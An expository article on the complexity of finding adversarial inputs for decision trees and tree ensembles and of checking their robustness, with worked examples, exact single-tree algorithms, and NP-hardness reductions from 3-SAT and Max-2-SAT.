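# The computational complexity of evading tree models and checking their robustness

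## Tree models, the two robustness questions and the language of complexity

A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of comparisons, each between one feature of the input and a fixed number. A bank might use one to grade loan applications, and an email provider might use one to filter spam. In practice, most tree models are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of tens or hundreds of trees into one prediction. They are especially popular for what *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls non-perceptual tasks, roughly those that use data in columns rather than images or sound.

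Small changes to an input can change a tree model's answer, as they can a neural network's. A changed input that the model assigns to a different class is called an evading input, or adversarial example. Spammers, for example, want to find such inputs. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) compared several kinds of model on recognizing handwritten digits and found that boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to evade, although their accuracy was competitive. Both attackers and defenders therefore need to know how fast the work of finding the smallest such change, or of proving that no small change exists, grows with the size of the model.

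### From one tree to an ensemble

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each feature. Every internal node of a decision tree holds the index of one feature and a threshold. If the feature's value is at most the threshold, the input moves to the left child; otherwise, it moves to the right child. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which holds either a class or a real number.

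An ensemble consists of K trees. The input runs through each of them separately and ends in one leaf per tree. Writing v₁, …, v_K for the values of those leaves, the ensemble computes

f(x) = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

and predicts class +1 if f(x) is greater than 0 and class −1 otherwise. Gradient-boosted trees, the kind that the widely used libraries XGBoost and LightGBM train, work like this. Some implementations pass the sum through a further function and compare the result with a threshold other than zero. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, require only that this function be increasing, in which case the extra step merely moves the cut-off for the sum. Other ensembles count votes: each tree names a class and the majority wins. If every leaf of a voting tree holds +1 or −1, the majority is simply the sign of the sum, so the same formula covers both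 designs. Problems with more than two classes break down into several two-class problems.

Consider a model with two features and two trees. Tree A first compares x₁ with 10. Inputs with x₁ ≤ 10 reach a leaf of value −2. For the rest, tree A gives −1 if x₂ ≤ 5 and +3 if not. Tree B has a single split and gives −1 if x₂ ≤ 7 and +3 if not.

| Inputs | Tree A | Tree B | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
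| x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 7 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ > 7 | −2 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| x₁ > 10 and x₂ ≤ 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| x₁ > 10 and 5 < x₂ ≤ 7 | +3 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| x₁ > 10 and x₂ > 7 | +3 | +3 | +6 | +1 |

In the second and fourth rows, the trees favor opposite classes, and the larger leaf value decides the prediction. A vote between them would be tied, so Calzavara and colleagues assume an odd number of trees when they study voting.

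### Why gradients do not help

Each row of the table describes a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the output is the same throughout each rectangle. This holds for every tree model. The inputs that end in a given leaf form a leaf box. If we take one leaf box from each tree and they all overlap, the overlap is also a box, and the whole sum is constant on it.

The usual way to attack a neural network is to compute the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, and take a step that way. The gradient of a tree model is zero inside a box and does not exist on the border between two boxes, so an attacker cannot use it to find the nearest border or what lies beyond it. An attacker can still query the model at many points, as some attacks designed for neural networks do. For a similar reason, methods for proving neural networks robust do not carry over to tree models.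 They work with continuous functions, and *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes tree models as "non-continuous step functions".

It helps that there are only finitely many boxes, because a question about infinitely many inputs becomes a question about a finite list. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) builds its method on this fact. But the list can be very long. The two trees above have three and two leaves, which makes six combinations, one of which is empty because no input has both x₂ ≤ 5 and x₂ > 7. An ensemble of 200 trees with eight leaves each has 8²⁰⁰ combinations, a 181-digit number. Many of these will also be empty, but an algorithm has to find out which.

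### Four distances and the minimal perturbation

Calling a change small requires a measure of its size. The vector δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) gives the amounts added to the features. Research on tree models uses four measures of the size of δ, and a change that is smaller than another under one measure can be larger under a different one.

In the model above, the input (7, 1) has sum −3, so its class is −1. One way to reach class +1 is to raise x₁ past 10 and x₂ past 5, a change of just over (3, 4). Another is to raise only x₂, past 7, a change of just over (0, 6). The remaining region of class +1, where x₁ > 10 and x₂ > 7, is no closer by any of the measures.

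| Distance | What it measures | Change (3, 4) | Change (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many δᵢ differ from 0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | \|δ₁\| + … + \|δ_d\| | 7 | 6 |
| L2 | √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) | 5 | 6 |
| L-infinity | the largest \|δᵢ\| | 4 | 6 |

The second change is smaller under L0 and L1, and the first is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. L0 suits an attacker who can rewrite a few fields of a record at will, while L-infinity suits small errors that may affect every feature at once. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that when features take only the values 0 and 1, L1 and L2 rank changes exactly as L0 does, and L-infinity is useless because every actual change has distance 1.

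Once a distance is fixed, the minimal perturbation of an input x is

r* = the smallest size of any δ for which x + δ and x receive different classes.

For the input (7, 1) it is 1, 6, 5 or 4, depending on the distance. In the last three cases no smallest change exists, because the boxes do not include their lower edges. Adding exactly 4 to x₂ gives 5, which still counts as "at most 5". Evasion requires adding more than 4, and any excess, however small, is enough. Calzavara and colleagues therefore add the smallest step that the computer's number format allows. Most of the literature ignores this issue, which matters only when a radius falls exactly on a threshold.

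### The robustness check and binary search

Often nobody needs r* itself. A bank may only want to know whether an error of up to 2 units in any field could change a decision. This is the robustness check at radius ε:

does any input x′ within distance ε of x receive a different class from x?

The answer is "yes" if an evading input exists and "no" if the model's output is stable around x. Calzavara and colleagues use "robust" only for inputs on which the model is both stable and correct, because a model that gives every input the same class is always stable but useless. In most complexity results, the distinction doesn't arise because the starting input is one that the model classifies correctly. Checking correctness takes only one run of the model in any case.

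Given r*, the check at any radius ε only requires comparing r* with ε. Conversely, binary search can locate r* using few checks. An evading input within distance ε is also within every larger distance, so as ε grows the answer switches from "no" to "yes" once, at r*. The search starts with one radius at which the answer is "no" and another at which it is "yes", runs the check halfway between them, keeps the half that contains the switch, and repeats. Twenty checks shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.

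For L-infinity, the search can be exact. The distance from x to a box is the largest gap, across all features, between x and the box's nearest edge, and every edge is a threshold in the model. So r* must equal the gap between some feature of x and one of that feature's thresholds. For the input (7, 1), the gaps are 3 (from 7 to 10), 4 (from 1 to 5) and 6 (from 1 to 7). A check slightly above 4 returns "yes" and one slightly above 3 returns "no", so r* = 4. A model with 10,000 splits needs at most 14 such checks. The two questions are therefore equally hard up to a modest factor, so for complexity theory it is enough to study the yes-or-no question.

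### P, NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the length of the input. For a robustness check, the input is x, ε and the whole model, including every threshold and leaf value. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length, such as the square or cube. Exponential growth is much faster. At length 100, an algorithm that takes the square of the length needs 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes at once, while one that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

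P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find those proofs quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking every pair in a given list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all groups of that size. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the algorithm that solves it can confirm a "yes" answer without a proof. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal.

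A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Suppose a program can turn any case of problem A into a case of problem B in polynomial time, so that the answer to the new case is "yes" exactly when the answer to the old one is. Then any fast algorithm for B can also solve A quickly, because we can translate each case of A and run the algorithm on the result. B is therefore at least as hard as A. To show that tree models are hard to check, one translates a problem already thought to be hard into a question about tree models, not the other way around.

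A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition has the form "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Kantchelian and colleagues proved their hardness result for tree ensembles by a reduction from 3-SAT.

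The class coNP is defined like NP, except that the "no" answers have short proofs. "This list of conditions has no solution" belongs to coNP, because a single solution refutes it. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some true statements of this kind have no short proof.

The problem of deciding whether an evading input exists within distance ε of x is in NP, because a proposed evading input can be checked quickly. One run of the model, which takes time at most proportional to the model's size, confirms that the input's class differs from that of x, and d subtractions give the distance. The evading input does not need an unreasonable number of digits, since its features can sit just past thresholds of the model. The opposite statement, that x is robust, belongs to coNP. A single evading input refutes it, but confirming it requires ruling out every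 box within reach, and nobody knows a proof method for ensembles in general that is always short.

Writers on tree models often treat this difference loosely. In *On ℓ_p-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define the check as deciding whether the class stays the same for all changes up to ε, and call this problem NP-complete. Taken literally, that version is coNP-complete, and computing r* is NP-hard rather than NP-complete because its answer is a number, not a yes or no. The conclusion still holds, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of the three problems would yield one for the others.

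### What a hardness proof establishes

All of this depends on the assumption that P and NP differ, which remained unproved at the start of December 2026. Fortnow firmly believes they differ but expects no proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%.

The exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result brings nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too much longer. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that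 the algorithm has no practical effect, because it amounts to trying all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store. The refutation leaves the NP-completeness of checking tree ensembles intact, but it removes the basis for any sharper claim that derived a specific exponential running time from the hypothesis.

Hardness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, it means that no polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly for every ensemble in a class of models. A proof needs only one family of hard ensembles, and the family a reduction produces may look nothing like what a training algorithm produces from real data. Kantchelian and colleagues note directly after their proof that ensembles from common training methods might be easy to evade in practice. Fortnow makes the more general point that even if P ≠ NP, solvers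 could work well on the problems people care about. Whether this is true for trained tree models has to be measured.

An algorithm that works for all ensembles also works for every special kind of ensemble. If a problem is hard in the worst case for a special kind, it is also hard for any larger class that contains it. But hardness for a larger class does not imply hardness for the special kinds within it. The hardness proof for arbitrary ensembles therefore leaves open whether robustness is easy to check for some restricted class that is still accurate enough to be useful, and Calzavara and colleagues start from this question.

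### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove inputs robust. It is sound if it never calls a non-robust input robust. It is also complete if it settles every case, so that a failure to prove robustness means an evading input exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. An incomplete verifier is more useful the less often it gives that answer.

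Attacks, by contrast, can overestimate robustness. A failed attack does not prove that no evading input exists, and Wang and colleagues warn of a "false sense of robustness" because later, more sophisticated attacks broke many defences that had looked strong against earlier ones. Each successful attack gives an upper bound on r*, and each proof by a sound verifier gives a lower bound. For the input (7, 1) and L-infinity distance, an attack might find (12, 6), at distance 5, while a verifier proves that no change within distance 3.5 alters the class. Then r* lies between 3.5 and 5, and an exact method is needed to establish that it is 4. Similarly, the true share of robust inputs in a test set is at least the share that a sound verifier can prove robust and at most the share that withstands an attack.

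Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be both sound and complete for all tree ensembles. A designer therefore has to give up polynomial worst-case running time, give up completeness, or restrict which ensembles can be used.

The difficulty of an exact check depends on the model and the distance. For a single tree, an algorithm can go through the leaves one at a time and measure how far each leaf's box is from x. With several trees, an evading input must lie in the overlap of one leaf box from each tree, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each added tree. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues bounded the time for an exact check under L-infinity distance by the smaller of two quantities, one of order n^K and the other of order (2Kn)^d. Each is polynomial when its exponent is fixed, so the problem is manageable with few trees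 or few features, but not with large numbers of both. The arrangement of the splits also matters, because trees interfere with one another only where they split on the same feature at nearby thresholds. Raising that feature to change one tree's output may then undo the change in another. The distance matters because L-infinity limits the change to each feature separately, while L1 and L2 limit the combined change, so an attacker must choose how to divide it among the features. Wang and colleagues proved that this difference is enough to make the problem NP-complete under L1 and L2 for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with one split and two leaves, even though it can be solved in polynomial time under L-infinity.

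## One decision tree

For a single tree, an exact algorithm can compute the minimal perturbation under any of the four distances in time proportional to the number of nodes. Chen and colleagues gave such an algorithm for L-infinity distance. Wang and colleagues extended it to the other distances, and Calzavara and colleagues then made the extended version as fast as the original.

### Passing a box down the tree

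The algorithm works out which inputs reach each node. These always form a box, which consists of one interval for each feature:

B = (l₁, r₁] × … × (l_d, r_d]

Each interval excludes its lower endpoint and includes its upper endpoint, because an input whose feature value equals a threshold goes left. For an input x, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Give the root a box in which every interval runs from −∞ to ∞.
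2. At a node that compares feature t with threshold η, copy the box to both children and change only interval t. The left child's upper edge becomes the smaller of r_t and η, and the right child's lower edge becomes the larger of l_t and η.
3. At every leaf whose class differs from that of x, measure the gap between x and the box in each feature. The gap is 0 if x_t lies inside the interval, x_t − r_t if it lies above, and l_t − x_t if it lies at or below the lower edge.
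4. Combine the gaps into the chosen distance for each of these leaves. The smallest of these distances is r*.

The same gaps work for all four distances because moving each feature to the nearest edge of its interval minimizes every change at once. No other point in the box is closer under any of the distances, so within a box an attacker never has to make a larger change to one feature to allow a smaller change to another.

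For example, a tree with two features might test x₁ ≤ 2 at its root. The left child, reached when the test holds, gives class A if x₂ ≤ 3 and class B otherwise. The right child gives A if x₂ ≤ 2 and B otherwise. The input (0, 0) goes left twice and has class A, so evading the tree requires moving the input to one of the two B leaves.

| B leaf | Gaps from (0, 0) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
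| x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 3 | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

Under L-infinity distance, r* is 2 and the nearest B leaf is the one on the right. Under L1 distance, r* is 3 and the nearest B leaf is the one on the left. The algorithm does the same amount of work for both distances, since it visits the same leaves and computes the same gaps.

In this example, L1 distance selects the change (0, 3) and L2 distance selects (2, 2). This contradicts *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021), which states that for trees of this kind L1 distance, squared L2 distance and any weighted sum of the two lead to the same solution. The claim is true within one leaf, where the nearest point is always the same, but it fails when the algorithm compares leaves.

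Weighting the features can also change which leaf is nearest. Features usually have different units, so Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada advise weighting or rescaling them. If a change in x₁ counts double, the L-infinity distance to the right-hand leaf rises from 2 to 4, and the left-hand leaf becomes nearer.

### From nd steps to n steps

Let n be the number of nodes. The version above stores a box with d intervals at every node, so computing all the boxes takes time of order nd. Measuring the gaps at the leaves also takes time of order nd. A common dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels per image. With each pixel as a feature, a tree with 1,000 nodes needs 784,000 intervals, nearly all copied unchanged from parent to child.

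The faster version keeps one box and one running distance while it walks through the tree. It changes one interval and updates the distance when it moves down to a child, and restores the old interval when it moves back up. Each node takes a fixed number of steps, regardless of the number of features, so the total is of order n.

A box only shrinks on the way down, so the gap in a feature can only grow. Under L-infinity distance, the new running distance is therefore the larger of the old one and the new gap. Chen and colleagues give pseudocode for this that starts the best distance found so far at 0. It should start at infinity, because a minimum that starts at 0 never changes.

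For the other distances, the old gap in the feature has to come out of the total before the new one goes in. Calzavara and colleagues use the rule

new distance = (D^p − g^p + h^p)^(1/p)

where D is the running distance, g the feature's old gap, h its new gap, and p is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2. L0 distance works in the same way, with a count of nonzero gaps. Suppose that the right-hand B leaf in the example were instead a node that tests x₂ ≤ 6. On arrival there, the gaps are (2, 2) and the L1 distance is 4. For its right child, the gap in x₂ rises from 2 to 6, and the distance becomes 4 − 2 + 6 = 8.

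Writing down the initial box takes d steps, which matters if the tree tests only a few of many features. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this by storing only the intervals that splits on the current path have changed. They call the running time optimal. An algorithm that skipped part of the tree could miss the nearest leaf of another class.

A robustness check at a fixed radius ε can often stop sooner. Every box below a node lies inside that node's box, so once the running distance at a node exceeds ε, all the boxes below it are also farther than ε and the search can skip that node's subtree.

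### Why one tree is easy

Every input ends in exactly one leaf, so the leaf boxes fill the whole space without overlapping. An input evades the model exactly when it lies in a leaf box of another class, so the nearest evading input is the nearest point in any of those boxes. A tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, so the list of boxes to search is shorter than the tree's description, whereas an ensemble's list of leaf combinations can be exponentially longer than the ensemble's description.

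Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state this argument as a theorem, for any measure of the size of a change and any limits on which changes are permitted. They study counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change in circumstances that would have led to approval for a rejected loan applicant. Finding this change is mathematically the same problem as finding the nearest evading input. Searching leaf by leaf finds the nearest point in each leaf of the desired class, so the applicant can choose from several options.

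Searching leaf by leaf is a slightly older idea. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a tree with 769 nodes to play the video game Pong by imitating a neural network, and it played perfectly. To compute r* under L-infinity distance, they solved one linear program for each leaf that led to a different move. A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. Computing r* took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five game states. They also tried Reluplex, an exact verifier for neural networks, on a network trained for the same game. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though they required much less precision.

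Bastani and colleagues also tested a tree with 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many, which took 36 to 40 seconds per state. The time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the tree. The linear programs were unnecessary because each inequality on a path through the tree involves a single feature, so moving each feature to the nearest edge of its interval solves the program directly.

Finding the exact answer is so fast that there is little reason to use an approximate one. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared their exact method with Feature Tweaking, an earlier method whose designers had claimed it was optimal for a single tree. On a breast cancer dataset, both took less than a millisecond, but the average L2 distance was 0.36 for Feature Tweaking and 0.13 for the exact method. On a credit dataset with categorical features, only 22% of the changes that Feature Tweaking proposed led to the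 desired class.

If all features are true-or-false, the L0 distance to a leaf is the number of tests on its path whose outcome must change. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, list this case as solvable in polynomial time and credit the result to earlier work. However, finding the smallest set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction is NP-hard even for one tree.

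### Constraints that keep the problem easy

So far, every feature could change independently of the others. In real data, some changes are impossible. For example, a person's age cannot fall, and a total must equal the sum of its parts. An evading input that breaks such a rule could not occur. Adding these rules cannot lower r*, but it can make r* much harder to compute.

Constraints on single features add almost no computation. A minimum age or a fixed country of birth is an interval, which the algorithm intersects with the leaf box before it measures the gaps. In the example, if x₁ cannot increase, the right-hand B leaf cannot be reached and r* under L-infinity distance rises from 2 to 3.

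Categorical features need slightly more work because data scientists usually encode a feature such as occupation as a group of 0/1 features, one per occupation, of which exactly one must equal 1. These features depend on one another but not on the rest, so in each leaf the algorithm can try every occupation the leaf allows, keep the one closest to the original input, and treat the other features as before.

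Linear constraints that link continuous features are harder to satisfy, because moving each feature to its nearest edge may violate them. Suppose the two features in the example must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. An attacker cannot reach the right-hand B leaf, which requires a sum above 4. The left-hand B leaf requires x₂ > 3, and its nearest point, just past (0, 3), violates the constraint. The attacker therefore also has to lower x₁ to −1, although no split on the path requires this. The minimal perturbation rises from 3 to 4 under L1 distance and from 2 to 3 under L-infinity.

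Each leaf still gives a separate problem, which is to find the closest point in the leaf's box that satisfies the constraints. This is a linear program for L1 and L-infinity distance and a convex quadratic program for L2, and both can be solved in polynomial time. Solving one program per leaf therefore also takes polynomial time. The same method handles oblique trees, whose splits compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found the minimal L2 change for an oblique tree in about 40 milliseconds per input on 784-pixel images of digits.

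L0 distance is an exception. Minimizing the number of changed features under linear constraints is NP-hard because it includes the NP-hard problem of finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries to a system of linear equations.

### Constraints that make one tree hard

Logical rules can restrict which combinations of true-or-false features are permitted. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) proved in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* that if these rules can be any list of "or" conditions, finding a permitted input with a different class is NP-hard, even for a decision stump and with no limit on the distance from the original input.

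A short reduction from 3-SAT shows why. Take any list of 3-SAT conditions on variables y₁, …, y_m. Make each variable a feature and add one more feature, z. The model is a stump that gives class B if z is true and class A if it is false. For every condition in the list, such as "y₁ is true, or y₂ is false, or y₃ is true", add the rule

z is false, or y₁ is true, or y₂ is false, or y₃ is true.

The all-false input has class A and satisfies every rule because z is false. An input has class B only if z is true, and the rules then reduce to the original conditions. A permitted evading input therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. The stump has only two leaves, so all the difficulty is in deciding whether the class B leaf contains a permitted input.

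Audemard and colleagues do not discuss integer constraints, but the hardness carries over to them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rule above becomes the linear inequality

(1 − z) + y₁ + (1 − y₂) + y₃ ≥ 1.

Linear inequalities over features that must be whole numbers are therefore enough to make a stump hard to check. Allowing fractions would turn the problem into an easy linear program, but its answer would be useless. Every list of conditions would appear to have a solution, because setting z to 1 and every other feature to ½ makes the left side 1.5. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada had a milder form of this problem when they let 0/1 features take fractional values and rounded the result. Some of the rounded inputs were far from optimal, and others did not belong to the desired class.

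They instead used mixed-integer solvers, which are exact but can take exponential time. On census data with almost 100 binary features, their method found the minimal change for an oblique tree in less than a second on average. The constraints only required each person to have one occupation, one marital status and so on, which is far simpler than a list of 3-SAT clauses.

How hard the problem is depends on the form of the rules. Audemard and colleagues showed that if each rule has at most two parts, the smallest set of features to flip can still be found in polynomial time. For example, "If income is at least $40,000, then it is at least $30,000" has two parts because it means "income is below $40,000, or it is at least $30,000". When a flip makes one part false, the other must be true, so there is never a choice about which other features must flip too.

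Rules with three parts can leave a choice of which features to change. Suppose that features a₁, …, a_m are true and z is false, that z must become true to change the class, and that for certain pairs the rules forbid z, a_i and a_j from all being true. It is easy to find a permitted change by making z true and every a_i false. Finding the smallest one requires making as few of the a_i false as possible while including at least one from every forbidden pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. The rules in this example are Horn rules, which have at most one part of the form "this feature is true". Audemard and colleagues proved that for Horn rules in general, some permitted change is easy to find but the smallest is NP-hard to find, even for a stump. This holds under L0, L1 and L2 distance but not under L-infinity, where all changes to 0/1 features are equally large, so any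 permitted change that changes the class is a smallest one.

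## Ensembles of many shallow trees: the reduction from satisfiability

Checking a single decision stump becomes hard when 3-SAT conditions restrict the permitted inputs. Checking an ensemble is hard even without such restrictions, because a separate tree can encode each condition. Kantchelian and colleagues used this idea in a paper first released as a preprint in 2015. Their proof needs only trees with three splits each.

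### From clauses to trees

A 3-SAT formula consists of conditions called clauses, each with three parts called literals, such as "y₂ is false". Given a formula with m clauses over the variables y₁, …, y_n, the reduction builds a model with one feature for each variable and the threshold 0.5 at every split. An input x represents the assignment in which y_i is true if x_i > 0.5 and false otherwise.

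Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. As soon as a test finds a true literal, the clause is true and the input reaches a leaf with value 1. If all three literals are false, the input reaches the one remaining leaf, which has value −m. In a formula with three clauses, the tree for "y₁ is false, or y₂ is false, or y₃ is true" works as follows.

1. If x₁ ≤ 0.5, the value is 1. Otherwise, test x₂.
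2. If x₂ ≤ 0.5, the value is 1. Otherwise, test x₃.
3. If x₃ > 0.5, the value is 1. Otherwise, the value is −3.

Suppose that an assignment makes k of the m clauses false. Then m − k trees give 1 and k trees give −m, so the ensemble computes

f(x) = (m − k) − km = m − k(m + 1).

If every clause is true, the sum is m and the class is +1. A single false clause outweighs all the true ones together, so if any clause is false, the sum is at most −1 and the class is −1. The inputs of class +1 are therefore exactly those that represent solutions of the formula.

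Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that deciding whether an ensemble gives class +1 to at least one input is NP-complete. A robustness check also needs a starting input of class −1. We can construct one by picking any clause, setting its three variables so that all its literals are false, and setting the other variables arbitrarily. This fails only for a clause that contains both a variable and its negation, but such a clause is always true, so we can delete it beforehand. An evading input then exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

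The translation creates seven nodes per clause, so it takes linear time. Since the robustness check is also in NP, it is NP-complete. The leaf values are integers with absolute value at most m, so the hardness does not depend on very large numbers. Unless P = NP, the problem cannot be solved even by a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time may grow polynomially with the numerical values.

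The result also implies that no polynomial-time method can merge an ensemble into one equivalent tree unless P = NP. Such a tree always exists, and a single tree is easy to check, so a polynomial-time merging method would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) note in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that neural networks are different, because an ensemble of networks is easy to rewrite as one network.

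### A formula with three clauses

Consider this formula over four variables:

- Clause 1: y₁ is true, or y₂ is true, or y₃ is true.
- Clause 2: y₁ is true, or y₂ is true, or y₄ is true.
- Clause 3: y₁ is false, or y₂ is false, or y₃ is true.

The ensemble has three trees whose leaves hold 1 or −3. The table gives its output for seven of the 16 assignments.

| Variables set to true | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum | Class |
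|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | −3 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| y₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| y₁ and y₂ | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| y₃ | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| y₄ | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| y₃ and y₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |

Let the starting input be (0, 0, 0, 0), which makes every variable false. Raising only x₁ or only x₂ past 0.5 evades the model, but raising both does not. Raising x₃ and x₄ together also evades it, but raising either one alone does not. The effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so an attacker cannot choose the feature values one at a time.

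Three of the four leaves in each tree hold the value the attacker wants, so the only difficulty is finding leaf boxes that overlap.

### A small radius does not remove the hardness

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input of class +1 is hard, even with no limit on its distance from x. A small change to their construction shows that the check does not become easier in general when ε is small and only a tiny region around x matters.

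The trees only test whether a feature is above 0.5, so the values for "true" and "false" can be arbitrarily close. Let 0.5 stand for false and 0.5 + ε for true. Any two assignments then differ by at most ε in each feature, so all 2ⁿ of them lie within L-infinity distance ε of the starting input, and the check at radius ε again decides whether the formula has a solution. This works for every ε above zero, so the problem is as hard for a radius of one millionth as for a radius of one.

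For L1 and L2 distance, the gap between the two values should be ε/n instead. Changing all n features then gives an L1 distance of at most ε, and the L2 distance is never larger than the L1 distance. A smaller gap doesn't help with L0 distance, which counts changed features, so an attacker still needs a budget of n to reach every assignment.

These cases are hard because the starting input is close to a threshold in every feature. If a feature has no threshold within ε of the input's value, no permitted change to that feature can alter the outcome of a test, so the check can ignore it. A smaller radius can therefore make the check much faster for a particular model and input. For whole-number features, such as a count of late payments, a radius below 1 permits no change. The construction shows only that no radius is small enough to make the check easy for all models and inputs.

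### Trees of depth two

Limiting the depth of the trees is another way to simplify an ensemble. The trees above have depth three, so the problem remains NP-complete under any depth limit of three or more.

The same construction does not work for depth two. Trees with two splits can represent two-literal clauses, but a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. Finding how many can be true at once is much harder. In the Max-2-SAT problem, the input is a list of two-literal clauses and a number k, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least k of the clauses true. This problem is NP-complete, and it translates directly into an ensemble of depth-two trees.

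Each clause becomes a tree with two splits and three leaves. The leaf for "both literals are false" holds 0, and the other two hold 1. One more tree consists of a single leaf with value ½ − k. If an assignment makes s clauses true, the ensemble computes

f(x) = s − k + ½,

which is positive exactly when s is at least k. For the starting input, take the assignment in which every variable is false and count its true clauses. If there are at least k, the answer to the Max-2-SAT problem is already "yes", and the translation can output any small model that has an evading input. Otherwise the starting input has class −1, and an evading input exists exactly when the answer is "yes".

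For example, take the four possible clauses on y₁ and y₂:

- y₁ is true, or y₂ is true.
- y₁ is true, or y₂ is false.
- y₁ is false, or y₂ is true.
- y₁ is false, or y₂ is false.

Every assignment makes exactly three of them true. For every input, the ensemble gives ½ when k = 3 and −½ when k = 4.

The argument about small radii also applies here, because every feature again has a single threshold. Wang and colleagues showed that under L-infinity distance the check takes polynomial time for ensembles of stumps, so depth two is the smallest depth at which it is NP-complete.

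An early hardness proof for tree ensembles also relied on counting. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*, proved that finding the minimum-cost set of actions that moves an input into a desired class is NP-hard. According to Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, the proof was a reduction from DNF-MAXSAT.

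*Extracting optimal actionable plans from additive tree models* (Lu, Cui and colleagues, 2017) gives a full reduction of this kind, from DNF-MAXSAT. In one of its examples, a telephone company uses a random forest to predict which customers will leave, and wants to know which offers, such as discounts, would change the prediction for a given customer. DNF-MAXSAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes at least m of K conditions true, where each condition has the form "a is true, and b is false, and c is true". Lu and colleagues turn each condition into a tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The forest's predicted probability for the desired class is the share of trees that output 1, and a valid plan must raise this share to at least m/K.

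The proof sets the reward for success and the cost of every action to zero, although the paper's definitions require both to be positive. This slip is harmless because a plan must reach the share m/K to be valid whatever the costs are, and deciding whether any valid plan exists is already hard.

Conditions with two literals are enough for this reduction too. The clause "a or b" holds when both are true, only a is true, or only b is true. Each of these three cases is an "and" condition with two literals, and no two can hold at once. If every clause of a Max-2-SAT problem is replaced with its three conditions, the number of conditions that hold therefore equals the number of clauses satisfied. Each condition needs a tree of depth two.

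### Majority votes

In the 3-SAT ensemble, a leaf of value −m can outweigh all the other trees. This is impossible in a random forest that counts votes, because every tree has the same weight. Trees that always vote the same way can replace the large leaf value, because they change how many of the other votes a class needs to win.

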